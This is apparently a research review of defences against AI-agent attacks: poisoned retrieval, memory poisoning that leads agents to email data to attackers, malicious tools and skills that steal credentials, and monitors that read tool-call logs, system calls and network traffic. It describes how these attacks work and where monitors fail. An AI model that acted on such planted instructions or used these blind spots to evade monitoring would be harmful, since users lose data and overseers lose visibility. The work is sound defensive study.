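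A failed adaptive attack is evidence for a defence only if the attack was a serious challenge. Three adaptive attacks, each aimed at a different layer, did no better against the defence than the ordinary attack. But even on the undefended system, they succeeded only 12%, 0.5% and 9% of the time, compared with 16% for the ordinary attack. One could produce poisoned documents for only 32 of the 72 target questions.

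With all the layers active, the source list kept every planted text chunk away from the model, however the attacker had worded it, so the test, in He's words, "had nothing to read". He then ran the attacks against the answer check alone, but the system refused nearly everything. It answered 17 of 213 attempts with the attack designed to get past this check, and 5 of 213 with the ordinary attack. An attack designed for a different layer got 18 answers, so the special design probably made no difference. Neither experiment shows much about how the defence would perform against a stronger attacker.

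The source list also had a gap that poisoned text could get through without an adaptive attack. Even with the planted chunks excluded, the attacker's answer appeared in 5 of 216 replies. In two cases that He examined from a later run, the false claim had reached the model through LightRAG's descriptions of objects and relationships, which carry no record of their source document. A genuine amendment that was missing from the list got through the same way, and the system answered 17 of 20 questions about it correctly. Closing the gap would block the poison, but it would probably also block genuine amendments until someone added them to the list.

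## Experiments on agents' tool-call logs

A poisoned text that gets past every filter may still change what the agent does. If the retailer's assistant normally looks up the policy, queries the sales database and replies, a session in which it also emails a stranger is unusual, even if the text that caused it looked ordinary. Several researchers have built detectors that read tool-call logs. In their experiments, the content of the calls often revealed tampering. The order of the calls was a much weaker sign, because harmless sessions often follow the same order as attacks.

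### Building a baseline of normal behaviour

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, built a detector that learns what normal sessions look like. It uses only what a gateway between the agent and its tools can record, which is each call's input, output and place in the sequence. One of their two test agents directs patients at a clinic. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, asks a triage tool which departments to recommend, and then calls a separate tool for each department to get a checklist for the visit. TraceAegis builds its baseline from past sessions and checks new ones against it:

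1. It gives each tool a level, based on how early the tool appears in past sessions. Some sessions call orthopaedics before psychiatry and others do the reverse, so those two tools share a level.
2. It splits each session into units with one tool per level. A session that visits both departments becomes two units, "keywords → triage → orthopaedics" and "keywords → triage → psychiatry".
3. A language model turns each unit into a rule, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics", and merges similar rules, so that knee pain or arm pain leads there.
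4. TraceAegis splits a new session in the same way. It flags the session if a unit has never occurred before. Otherwise, the language model checks whether each unit satisfies its rule.

A triage tool that sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry would pass the check on order, because many patients go from triage to psychiatry, but fail the check on content, because no rule connects back pain with psychiatry.

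This approach requires many normal sessions. Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 for each agent and seem to have tested on about 300 of them, which would leave 1,000 for the baseline. Both agents also follow a fixed workflow. A general assistant that handles a different request every few minutes would produce many new sequences, most of them harmless. The baseline sessions also have to be free of attacks. TraceAegis adds relationships between tools as it processes more sessions but never removes any, so an attack in the original data would become part of the baseline.

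Liu and colleagues report F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of attacks caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

TraceAegis's F1 ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 for the clinic agent, exceeding 0.94 with three of the five language models tested, and from 0.74 to 0.94 for the second agent, which handles purchase requests. With DeepSeek-V3, the best of the five for the clinic, TraceAegis caught 289 of 300 abnormal clinic sessions. The reported precision implies that it also flagged about 10 of 300 harmless ones, or 3%. Half of the test sessions were abnormal. If one session in 100 were, the same error rates would give a precision of about 23%.

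For the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 sessions with an unfamiliar sequence of tool calls, but only 130 of the 150 with a familiar sequence and the wrong content. Some of these sessions involved no tampering, only a user request outside the agent's job, such as a search for sensitive files.

### Names and order of calls, or their content

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much each part of the log contributes to detecting attacks. Zavrak represents each session as a graph, with a node for each tool call. Edges join consecutive calls and calls where part of one tool's output reappears in another's input. A neural network then uses the whole graph to classify the session as harmless or attacked.

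Zavrak compared the metadata of each call with its content. The metadata are the tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of its inputs. The content consists of embeddings of the inputs and the response. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions covering 80 tasks. In the attacked sessions, someone had altered a tool's inputs, outputs or both.

The results depended heavily on how Zavrak divided the sessions into training and test sets. These are the AUROCs for one type of network:

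| Information | Random split | No task in both sets |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

A random split puts sessions of the same task in both the training and test sets, so a classifier can learn to recognise tasks instead of attacks. Suppose the retailer collects 100 sessions that count returns with the database tool, 90 of them attacked, and 100 that draft emails with the search tool, ten of them attacked. A classifier that labels every database session an attack and every search session normal will be right 90% of the time on a random split, but its rule won't help on a new task, such as booking couriers. Keeping all sessions of a task in the same set prevents this, and it lowered the metadata result by 26 points.

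The graph contributed little. A set of decision trees achieved the best result on RAS-Eval, an AUROC of 0.975, using only pooled embeddings, with no information about the order of the calls. It caught 93% of attacked sessions and flagged 7% of harmless ones. If one session in 100 were attacked, only about 12% of the flagged sessions would be attacked ones. On ATBench, a collection of 999 shorter sessions with more varied attacks, no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.784.

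Zavrak also broke down the results of one graph network run by type of attack. In this dataset, the network caught 87% of sessions in which both inputs and outputs had changed, 82% of those with only a changed output, and 37% of those with only a changed input. Input changes are hard to detect when they barely alter an embedding, as when one file path is swapped for another.

The detector may also have been recognizing the language model rather than the tampering, because all the attacked sessions came from one model, GLM-4-Flash, while the harmless ones came from eight. Zavrak checked that metadata could not identify the model, but the wording of its tool calls might. There were too few harmless sessions from GLM-4-Flash to rule this out.

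### What sets off false alarms

Monitors that read the content of tool calls also raise false alarms. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) used harmless tool outputs from two agent benchmarks to re-test classifiers that look for planted instructions, and found false-positive rates from 0% to over 90%. The classifier ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of the tool outputs on one benchmark and 67% on the other. Testing it on ordinary text would not have revealed the problem. A typical false alarm was a message confirming a password, with no instruction in it.

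Errors also add up over a session. On the first benchmark, ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of outputs but would have stopped 69% of tasks, because a task can make several calls and one flagged output is enough to stop it.

*DriftNet* (2026) describes a detector that analyzes whole sessions. It raised 14 false alarms on tasks that were absent from its training data. Some came from ordinary browsing, where the agent opened an outside site and collected its links, and others came from routine maintenance, such as applying security patches, running clean-up commands and reading logs. The detector gave 12 of the 14 an attack probability above 99%, so a higher threshold would have removed few of them.

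### Memory attacks and the "recall, then send" pattern

Leong studied a simpler signal and found that a detector can catch nearly every attack and still be of little use. In the experiments, an attacker plants a document that tells the agent to save a rule about where to send emails. In a later session, the agent retrieves the rule and emails information to the attacker. The memory tool lists only the titles of notes, so the agent has to open the note to learn the address. A successful attack should leave a call that recalls a note in the log, followed by a call that sends an email.

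In 2,520 sessions with nine open models, this pattern appeared in 1,879 of 1,919 successful attacks (98%) and 40 of 601 failed ones (7%). Flagging every session with the pattern gave an AUROC of 0.956. A classifier trained on 19 features, such as the number of calls of each kind, reached 0.990.

The classifier's result had a leak much like the one Zavrak found. The 2,520 sessions had only 22 different combinations of the 19 features, and 2,517 sessions had a combination that also appeared in the training data. A lookup table of the combinations did as well as the classifier. When Leong held out whole combinations, the classifier did no better than calling every session an attack.

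In five further experiments, the pattern appeared in all 289 successful attacks that had to go through a logged memory tool. When the framework fetched the note itself, the log contained no recall to detect. In a separate comparison with GPT-4.1, the classifier caught all 39 successful attacks that went through the memory tool and none of the 57 in which the framework fetched the note.

The more serious problem was that every session in the original data contained an attack, successful or not. Leong then ran 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models. The agent's memory held ordinary facts such as deadlines and contacts, or nothing, and its task was to send a status email to the team. The classifier flagged 24.7% of the sessions in which the agent could choose whether to consult its memory and 57.6% of those in which it had to. It flagged every harmless session in which a recall came before an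 email, and none of the others.

The share of sessions the classifier flagged depended on the model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 sent their emails without looking anything up, so it flagged none of their sessions. It flagged 76% to 100% of sessions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models, which checked their notes first. But when GPT-4.1 could search its notes by meaning instead of opening them by title, it looked something up before 82.5% of harmless emails, so upgrading the memory tool alone could make the classifier raise many more false alarms.

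Leong calculated the precision that would follow if the classifier caught 98% of attacks:

| Harmless sessions flagged | Precision if 0.1% are attacks | If 1% are attacks | If 10% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.7% | 0.40% | 3.85% | 30.6% |
| 57.6% | 0.17% | 1.69% | 15.9% |
| 100% | 0.10% | 0.98% | 9.8% |

At a prevalence of 1%, then, precision is at most 3.85% in the measured range, or about 25 false alarms for each real attack.

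### Why a precondition is weak evidence

In Leong's set-up, the attack cannot succeed unless the agent recalls a note before sending an email. This pattern is evidence of an attack only to the extent that it is more common in attacks than in harmless sessions. It is about four times as common at the lower false-positive rate (98% against 24.7%) and 1.7 times as common at the higher rate. For an agent that always checks its notes, it is no more common in attacks than in harmless sessions. Precision in the last row of the table is therefore no higher than the base rate, which means a flagged session is no more likely to be an attack than one picked at random.

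The absence of the pattern is more informative than its presence. If every memory lookup goes through a logged tool, a session with no recall before the email cannot contain this kind of attack. An investigator who already knows that such an attack has happened could rule out 42% to 75% of harmless sessions this way, but would need to read the content of the remaining sessions.

The pattern can appear even when an attack fails. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced it in all 20 of their attacked sessions. They retrieved the planted rule but emailed only the legitimate recipient and sent nothing to the attacker.

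One remedy is to flag emails sent outside the company. This raised no false alarms in the 4,160 harmless sessions, but only because all their emails went to colleagues. Leong therefore ran 200 sessions in which the agent had a legitimate reason to write to a client, supplier or auditor. The agent sent 129 such emails, and the check necessarily flagged them all. Limiting the check to emails that followed a recall still left 58 of the 129, or 45%, wrongly flagged. A list of approved recipients might do better, but Leong did not test one.

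An earlier version of the paper recommended the pattern as a first filter, followed by a check on recipients. Leong has withdrawn that recommendation and now says the pattern is not a deployable detector. Leong has also withdrawn a claim that the classifier worked on newer commercial models, because the released files contain no data to support it.

Leong preregistered the studies of harmless sessions, filing the hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. This makes it harder to drop an unwelcome result or choose a flattering analysis afterwards. One hypothesis, that false alarms would increase with the number of stored facts, was wrong. The rate was 0% with no facts, 58% with one and 52% with five. The preregistrations did not cover the classifier itself, so its high AUROC has weaker support than the false-positive rates that cast doubt on it.

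### Checking a memory before the agent acts on it

Some poisoned memories would not change the sequence of tool calls. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tests notes that are merely false. In one example, a user has 20 Spotify playlists, and the attacker plants conversations that give the number as 15. An agent that relies on the false note makes the same calls as one that relies on a true note, but gives a different answer. A filter that reads the note as the agent saves it also has little evidence of poisoning, since the text contains no instruction, odd formatting or suspicious address.

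Attacks with more elaborate notes are easier to catch when the notes are added to memory. *MEMSAD* (2026) describes a detector that looks for unusual embeddings among new memory entries. In the paper's tests, it caught every entry from two published attacks, MINJA, which gets the agent to save malicious records during ordinary requests, and AgentPoison, which uses text optimised so that a trigger phrase will retrieve it. The detector may not work as well on a plain false statement about playlists, because its embedding would probably be close to those of true statements about playlists.

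The memory system can also hinder an attack. Mem0, a memory product that has a language model rewrite each note before storing it, removed AgentPoison's optimised wording, and searches then never retrieved the planted notes. The rewriting takes about three seconds per note. It removes unusual wording but would presumably keep a false number.

### Logs from agents in ordinary use

No published study appears to have tested these detectors on logs from agents doing ordinary work. Zavrak used research benchmarks and left testing on real attack logs to future work. Leong generated every session for the experiments.

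Liu and colleagues tested the detector TraceAegis at a technology company, where an internal team attacked an agent that looks for vulnerabilities in software. The agent normally collects information, prepares it, analyses the code, checks the running program and writes a report. In one attack, a file in a code repository changed the agent's settings so that it wrote the report before checking the program. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 planted anomalies of this kind (94%). Liu and colleagues give no false-positive rate for the trial, and they ran the attacks in a sandbox, so the trial shows little about how the detector would perform in normal use.

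Real logs may also contain less information than the experimental ones. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that even detailed logs may not provide enough evidence. *AgentSpy* (2026) notes that an agent's log may omit what its helper scripts do, which is one reason to monitor programs or network traffic from outside the agent.

*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) works through an example with GPT-Researcher, an agent that searches for information and writes reports. After a user reports a problem, an analyst uses the log to rule out a model error and a manipulated web page, leaving a poisoned knowledge base as the remaining suspected cause. The log records the agent's steps, such as planning an outline, but not which function fetched the poisoned text. An automated search of the source code finds 1,895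 calls that could have brought in outside content, and without a further tool to narrow them down, the analyst would have to inspect each one by hand.

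## Experiments on compromised tools: code scans and network traffic

A malicious tool that still returns the right answers leaves little trace in a tool-call log. The retailer can scan the tool's code and description for malicious content before installing it, or watch what the tool does when it runs. Researchers have tested both approaches, though mostly on separate sets of tools. No published study appears to have compared a code scanner with a traffic monitor on the same attacks.

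### Which harmful code scanners miss

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, tested six scanners on 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, such as stealing credentials, deleting files or tying up the processor. They had language models write 100 small malicious tools of each kind, and ran each tool to confirm that it did its harm. They then inserted the harmful functions into 5,727 real tools from public directories. Another 4,846 real tools, from 1,147 code repositories, served as harmless examples. These are the averages over all 13 behaviours:

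| Scanner | Purely malicious tools missed | Altered real tools missed | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 0.6% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Any of the six | 26% | 8% | 66% |

VirusTotal, a service that runs files past many antivirus engines, caught 4 of the 1,300 altered tools it was given and none of the purely malicious ones. It raised no false alarms, but this means little because a program that never flags anything would also raise none. Bandit, which looks for insecure patterns in Python code, caught most of the altered tools but also flagged nearly two-thirds of the harmless repositories, because ordinary programs contain the same patterns.

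An alarm from Tencent's or AntGroup's scanner was almost no evidence that a real tool had been altered. Each scanner flagged about 37% of the altered tools and a similar share of the harmless repositories. The comparison is rough because Hu and colleagues counted altered items by tool and harmless ones by repository. These false alarms help explain why some scanners caught more altered tools than purely malicious ones, because they were already flagging much of the real code before anyone altered it.

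Among the purely malicious tools, Cisco's scanner missed only 1% to 7% of those that sent data to another machine, misused stolen credentials there or downloaded a program, but at least 91% of every other kind. Code that contacts an outside server is evidently easier to recognise than code that deletes a database record. Even combined, the six scanners missed 85% of the purely malicious tools that hijacked the graphics processor and 76% of those that encrypted the user's files, perhaps because harmless programs also do heavy computation and encrypt files.

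Flagging a tool whenever at least one scanner reported a problem gave the highest overall accuracy, 81%. But 86% of the test items were malicious, so flagging every item would have been more accurate. Two of the researchers read 200 of the harmless tools that the combined scanner had flagged and found nothing explicitly malicious in them.

### Disagreement over real skills

Scanners disagree just as much about published skills. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 listings in ClawHub, the public registry for the AI agent OpenClaw. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 listings, but all three flagged only 446. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found that agreement between any two scanners on the registry was at most 0.082, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of the disagreement arises because the scanners check for different things, such as known malware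 or excessive permissions. A registry that blocked skills based on one scanner would still miss the threats that scanner doesn't detect.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) set a separate alert threshold for each of three scanners, ranging from one alert to 11. Harmless and malicious skills had overlapping alert counts, so no threshold could fully separate them. Adding a small language model to Cisco's skill scanner did not remove its false alarms.

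A detector trained on labelled skills can perform well on familiar collections but poorly on new ones. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined skills from 13 public sources into a final set of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills. When they split the skills at random, a simple classifier based on word frequencies averaged an F1 of 0.93 across the two classes. When they tested it on sources it had not been trained on, it still caught 95.6% of malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of harmless ones. It seems to have learned what harmless skills look like in particular collections, much as Zavrak's classifiers learned to recognise tasks.

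### Following data from file to file

A skill's harmful purpose may not appear in any one file. *MalSkills* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a skill presented as a tool for diagnosing connection problems. Its instructions tell the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files. A settings file adds the user's Amazon cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads the bundle to an outside server. Each file makes sense as part of a troubleshooting tool, and the theft becomes clear only when someone follows the credentials from one file to the next.

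MalSkills, their detector, does this in three steps:

1. It lists the skill's sensitive operations, such as reading a file, running a command or contacting a server. A set of 2,665 rules finds the familiar ones in code, and a language model looks for unfamiliar ones and for those that the written instructions only imply.
2. It works out what data each operation uses and draws a graph of how the data moves. In the example, the graph connects the credentials file to the upload.
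3. It compares the graph with known malicious patterns, and a language model then judges the evidence in context.

Wang and colleagues tested MalSkills on 100 distinct malicious skills from earlier attacks on ClawHub and 100 popular harmless ones. MalSkills caught 92 of the malicious skills and flagged 5 of the harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.93. Cisco's skill scanner, the best of five competitors, caught 93 but flagged 22 harmless skills. The weakest competitor, which relies mainly on fixed text patterns, caught 4 and flagged 25 harmless skills.

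The language model's final judgement did most to limit false alarms. Without it, MalSkills flagged 49 of the harmless skills and caught only 82 of the malicious ones. Without the rules in the first step, it caught only 27 malicious skills. Removing the known patterns from the third step changed nothing. With four other language models, MalSkills caught 70 to 95 malicious skills and flagged 5 to 24 harmless ones, so an operator who switches models would have to measure the error rates again.

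Most of the remaining missed skills did harm through persuasion, for example by sending users to a download elsewhere. Such a skill may contain no sensitive operation for the first step to find.

Wang and colleagues then scanned 150,108 skills from seven public marketplaces. MalSkills flagged 620, and manual review confirmed that 400 were malicious, a precision of 65%. Most of the 400 stole data, and 262 came from three marketplaces that already screened their skills or said they did. The researchers reviewed only the flagged skills, so they could not tell how many malicious ones MalSkills missed.

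MalSkills had a far lower false-positive rate on the marketplaces than in the test on 100 hand-picked skills. At the test's rate of 5%, it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms on the marketplaces, but it raised 220, or roughly 0.15%. The test rate was based on only five errors, and the popular skills in the test may do more things that look risky, such as installing software.

### What shows up only when a tool runs

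Some failures depend on how an agent combines tools that are each harmless. Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, studied six common mistakes by the developers of MCP servers. Checks of a server's description and settings can find four of them:

- approval rules that exist only in a tool's description
- unrestricted inputs for sensitive values such as recipients
- missing audit logs
- no validation of risky inputs by the server

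In a small test, these checks found all 12 mistakes of these four kinds but raised 9 false alarms in the 12 cases without one. Their F1 of 0.727 does not show how rarely they cleared a sound design.

Finding the other two mistakes requires a record of an actual run. One is forwarding protected data from one tool to another. A description can show that one tool reads private email and another sends messages, but not whether private text ended up in a message. The other is letting text from an image control a tool. In one experiment, the attacker's chosen destination appeared only in an attached image, and the agent sent its message there in all five runs. After the researchers added safeguards to the server, the agent still read the image and sent a message, but never to the attacker.

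Repairing tools to pass code checks did not always make them safer. Hao and Tan repaired three sets of tools until a code analyser found nothing wrong. Attacks then succeeded less often against two of the sets, but the success rate against the third, which handled documents, rose from 8% to 25%. The test had only a few dozen runs, so the rise may be partly due to chance.

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Unlike network traffic, system calls can reveal harm that stays on the local machine, and they also record actions that the agent's transcript leaves out. When a tool secretly copied credentials into a log file, detectors using system calls had an average AUROC of 0.976, compared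 with 0.586 for those using the transcript and tool descriptions. When the attack was misleading text in a retrieved document, detectors using the transcript and tool descriptions did better, scoring 0.906 compared with 0.703 for those using system calls.

King and colleagues also compared a scan with monitoring on 1,871 sessions involving MCP servers. They ran Cisco's scanner in a mode that matches tool descriptions against fixed rules. It caught 15.9% of the attacks and flagged 16.3% of the other sessions, which is no better than chance. Its true error rate on those other sessions is slightly lower, because some of them used a tampered server whose attack had not taken effect. Of the 82 tampered versions, 52 had a description identical to the original's, so no scanner that reads only descriptions could have caught them. The monitor, a language model trained on system calls, caught 98.1%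 of the attacks and flagged 2.6% of the other sessions.

Monitoring a running tool does not help if the baseline for normal behavior is wrong. With its default settings, Falco, a widely used program that checks system calls against rules, flagged every session in the experiment. Its rules treat opening a command shell or writing a hidden temporary file as suspicious. That is reasonable on a web server, but the coding agent routinely did both.

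### How ShieldNet reads network traffic

ShieldNet, the monitor that Yuan and colleagues built for tools that give the right answers while doing covert harm, examines the network traffic from each tool call:

1. It records every packet that enters or leaves the machine and sends web traffic through the local proxy for decryption. It also blocks a newer web protocol, QUIC, that some applications would otherwise use to bypass the proxy.
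2. It turns the packets into a list of events in order of time, one per line, such as "looked up the address of api.example.com". Each line gives the time, the kind of event, the two machines involved and a short summary. ShieldNet adds the decrypted web requests as events of their own and filters out unrelated traffic, such as software updates.
3. A small language model with 0.6 billion parameters reads the list and answers "benign" or names an attack. Yuan and colleagues trained it on labelled examples of both.

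For the tool that tells the time while copying device configurations, the list shows the user's question, then dozens of exchanges with a device on the internal network, and finally the correct time. ShieldNet identified the attack, but GPT-4.1 classified the same list as harmless on the grounds that the user had asked for the time and received it.

To train and test the monitor, Yuan and colleagues inserted 29 attacks from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, into the tools of 139 real MCP servers. The resulting dataset had 24,756 altered tools and 1,224 harmless ones. They confirmed that each attack appeared in the captured traffic. They also chose the attackers' addresses at random from a range that harmless tools contacted too, so that a detector could not succeed by memorising addresses. They trained on 30 servers and tested on the other 109.

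These results are per tool, and a tool counts as flagged if any of its runs is flagged. The shares of altered tools caught are calculated from the published error rates.

| Detector | What it reads | Altered tools caught | Harmless tools flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Descriptions | 1% | 0.9% | 0.026 |
| GPT-5.2 | Tool inputs and outputs | 1% | 1.2% | 0.026 |
| Suricata | Traffic | 3% | 0% | 0.062 |
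| Safe-NID | Traffic | 100% | 100% | 0.974 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Traffic | 81% | 28.4% | 0.886 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Traffic | 82% | 26.5% | 0.897 |
| ShieldNet | Traffic | Over 99% | 2.2% | 0.998 |

No detector that read only descriptions or inputs and outputs had an F1 above 0.051. This is unsurprising, because the attacks leave all of these unchanged. None of the scanners in this test examined the code that contained the attack, so the comparison does not show that monitoring traffic is better than reading code.

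False-positive rates are more informative than F1 here because so few of the test items were harmless. Safe-NID, an existing intrusion detector, flagged every item and still had an F1 of 0.974. The general-purpose language models flagged 26.5% to 34.4% of harmless tools when they read the traffic, mostly because they mistook routine address lookups between the test machines for an intruder exploring the network. ShieldNet's training data included such lookups.

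### How many alarms to expect

ShieldNet had an F1 of 0.995 and a false-positive rate of 0.8% per trace (the traffic from a single tool call). At that rate, a company whose agents make 10,000 harmless tool calls a day would get 80 false alarms. If the agents also made ten malicious calls and ShieldNet caught them all, one alarm in nine would be real. The large language models had false-positive rates of 12.6% to 17.3% per trace, which would mean 1,260 to 1,730 false alarms a day.

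Those figures are for traces that ShieldNet reads after the call finishes. It can also monitor traffic as it arrives by repeatedly checking the most recent events. When it checked 100 events at a time, it flagged 2.9% of harmless traces, or 290 a day in the example, and raised the alarm on average 5.8 seconds after the attack was complete. Checking 30 events at a time cut the delay to 0.4 seconds but raised the false alarm rate to 16.5%. At either setting, stolen data would usually be gone before anyone could respond.

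The false alarms came mainly from tools that need to exchange data with outside services, such as those that post to social media or fetch market prices. Yuan and colleagues suggest giving each server a list of services it may contact. Without decrypting the traffic, ShieldNet flagged 90% of harmless tools, because it could not distinguish the agent's own encrypted requests to its language model from transfers of stolen data.

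All of these results are for hidden code that acts on every call, runs on the monitored machine and causes harm visible in network traffic. The benchmark includes attacks that send data in small pieces to avoid notice, but Yuan and colleagues describe no test against an attacker who knew how ShieldNet worked. They also demonstrated ShieldNet on a live coding agent, but with malicious servers, so the demonstration gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary work.

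### Is this anomaly detection?

ShieldNet's training set had 5,791 examples of attacks, each labelled by type, and only 228 of harmless traffic. This makes it, at least by design, a classifier of known attacks rather than an anomaly monitor, which would start from a baseline of normal behaviour.

Yuan and colleagues argue that ShieldNet has learned what normal traffic looks like and flags any activity that doesn't fit. They excluded three attacks from training, and ShieldNet still detected them with an F1 of 0.949 to 0.982. But these attacks resembled ones in the training data, and when ShieldNet had to name them, it gave them the labels of the most similar attacks it had been trained on. For example, it labelled traffic signalling, in which a program sends a secret pattern of packets to open a connection, as "port knocking", a form of the same technique. The results on unfamiliar harmless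 tools are better evidence for their view. On 17 categories of server absent from training, the false-positive rate was 2.6%, only slightly higher than the 2.0% on familiar categories.

In a harder test of their system-call detectors, King and colleagues excluded whole families of attack from training, such as all attacks that steal credentials. The best detector still reached an average AUROC of 0.922, so training on some attacks evidently helps a detector recognize kinds it has never seen. Neither study trained a detector on harmless sessions alone, which would show how much the baseline contributes by itself.

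Such a detector may also learn patterns that are normal for only one system. King and colleagues trained four detectors on sessions from one agent and tested them on sessions from another. Three still had an AUROC of at least 0.84, but the fourth fell to 0.662. It had relied on the number of temporary files, which the first agent created in every session but the second often did not create.

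## Trials of malware scanners on live package registries

The software at the retailer's returns counter also loads packages from PyPI or npm, where anyone can publish. PyPI alone receives about 2,500 releases a day. Several research teams have run malware scanners on new releases as they are published. Nearly all uploads are harmless, so these trials give a much better estimate of how many false alarms a scanner would raise than a test set that is half malware.

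### What the scanners look for

Most package scanners read code without running it. They check code that runs during installation especially closely, because it needs no further action from the victim. npm automatically runs any install scripts a package declares, with all the installing user's privileges, and a Python package can run code in the same way through a file called setup.py. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, found that 72% of 6,420 malicious npm releases used install scripts. In 21%, the scripts were the only malicious part. But legitimate build tools use install scripts too, to set themselves up.

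Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, built a PyPI scanner that shows what else can count as evidence. It looks for:

- calls to 215 sensitive functions, such as those that read files, run commands or contact a server
- suspicious sequences of calls, such as collecting details about the machine and then opening a network connection, as a program that steals credentials might
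- signs of obfuscation, meaning code disguised to make it hard to read
- web addresses, and the number of files of each type

Obfuscated code often contains long encoded strings, which tend to have high entropy. D-SCAN applies the same measure to attention, but here it reflects how evenly a string uses different characters. A string that repeats one letter has an entropy of 0 bits per character, English text has about 4, and a long string in Base64, a common encoding, can approach 6.

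Malicious releases can also have unusual metadata. In March 2026, an attacker hijacked axios, a popular JavaScript library for web requests. Elastic Security Labs reported that the malicious releases listed a different maintainer email from all earlier releases.

None of these signs proves that a package is malicious. Guo and colleagues point out that the same function can run a build script or give an attacker remote control, so a scanner that detects what code can do must still determine the code's purpose.

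### Why PyPI switched off its own scanner

PyPI introduced automated malware checks in 2020 and disabled them two years later. For *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022), Vu, Newman and Meyers interviewed two PyPI maintainers and an academic researcher to find out what had gone wrong. An administrator was willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports. PyPI was already removing about 20 malicious packages a week, which took up all of that time at a minute each.

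The administrators therefore considered even a false-positive rate of 0.01% too high, although it would have meant only two false alarms among the 20,000 weekly releases. The scanners that Vu and colleagues tested were nowhere near that. These are the shares of packages with at least one alert when the scanners read only setup.py:

| Scanner | Malicious packages | Random harmless packages | Popular harmless packages |
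|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI's own checks | 59% | 15% | 33% |
| OSS Detect Backdoor | 51% | 33% | 42% |
| Bandit4Mal | 67% | 70% | 80% |

At a 15% false-positive rate, PyPI's checks would raise about 3,000 false alarms a week, which would take 50 hours to review. When the scanners read all the Python files, they caught more malware but flagged up to 97% of popular packages. Requiring more alerts before flagging a package didn't solve the problem, because no malicious package set off more than three of PyPI's setup.py alerts, while one harmless package set off 45.

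The administrators could accept missing some malware. They believed that a skilled attacker would get past any scanner, and mainly wanted to clear out frequent, crude attacks. Outside companies and researchers were already scanning PyPI, sorting through the false alarms themselves and reporting what they found, partly for the publicity.

### One detector at a registry and at a company

Montaruli and colleagues ran their detector on 91,949 PyPI releases over 37 days in spring 2025. The stream contained 216 known malicious releases, or about one in 425. The daily figures here follow from their published counts:

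| Maximum false-positive rate | Malicious releases caught | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 | 247 | 2% |
| 1% | 180 | 21 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 2.2 | 53% |
| 0.05% | 77 | 0.9 | 69% |

They chose 0.1% for the registry, which gave about 2.5 real finds and 2.2 false alarms a day. They calculate that checking the false alarms would take 15 minutes a week, within the administrators' limit. Checking the real finds as well brings the total to about 33 minutes. Keeping false alarms this low meant that the detector missed 124 of the 216 malicious releases.

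The trial for a large software company used the 10% threshold, which had caught 91% of the malware on PyPI. The company depended on 584 Python packages, which had 1,596 releases in the same 37 days. The detector raised 46 false alarms, or 1.2 a day. A security team can easily check that many, whereas the same threshold would give PyPI's staff about four hours of checking every day.

The main reason is that the company had 43 releases a day to check, while PyPI had about 2,500. The detector also flagged only 2.9% of the company's releases, well below the nominal 10%. Its harmless training examples included many highly ranked PyPI packages, so it had probably learned what established packages look like.

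No attack hit the company's dependencies during the trial, so every alarm was false and the trial gives no detection rate. The same happened in a two-month trial at another company, where the scanner in *MOLOT System Card* (2026) checked 2,672 packages that developers had requested. It flagged 9.2% of them, about four a day, and all the flagged packages were harmless.

### High precision, unknown misses

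MalGuard, the detector of Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MALGUARD*, considers how central each sensitive function is to a package's code. It draws a graph in which each node is a function and each edge is a call from one function to another. One of its measures of centrality is

C(v) = deg(v) / (N − 1)

where deg(v) is the number of connections that function v has and N is the number of functions in the graph. In a package with 11 functions, a command-running function connected to five others scores 0.5. The same function connected to one other scores 0.1, which looks less suspicious. A classifier then uses the scores of several hundred functions to judge the package.

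Between 21 December 2024 and 28 January 2025, MalGuard scanned 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI. It flagged 144, and manual review confirmed that 113 were malicious, a precision of 78%. It averaged 3.7 alarms a day, of which 0.8 were false. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were harmless test packages uploaded as demos. The other six were pranks, such as a package that displays "Crazy Thursday" messages.

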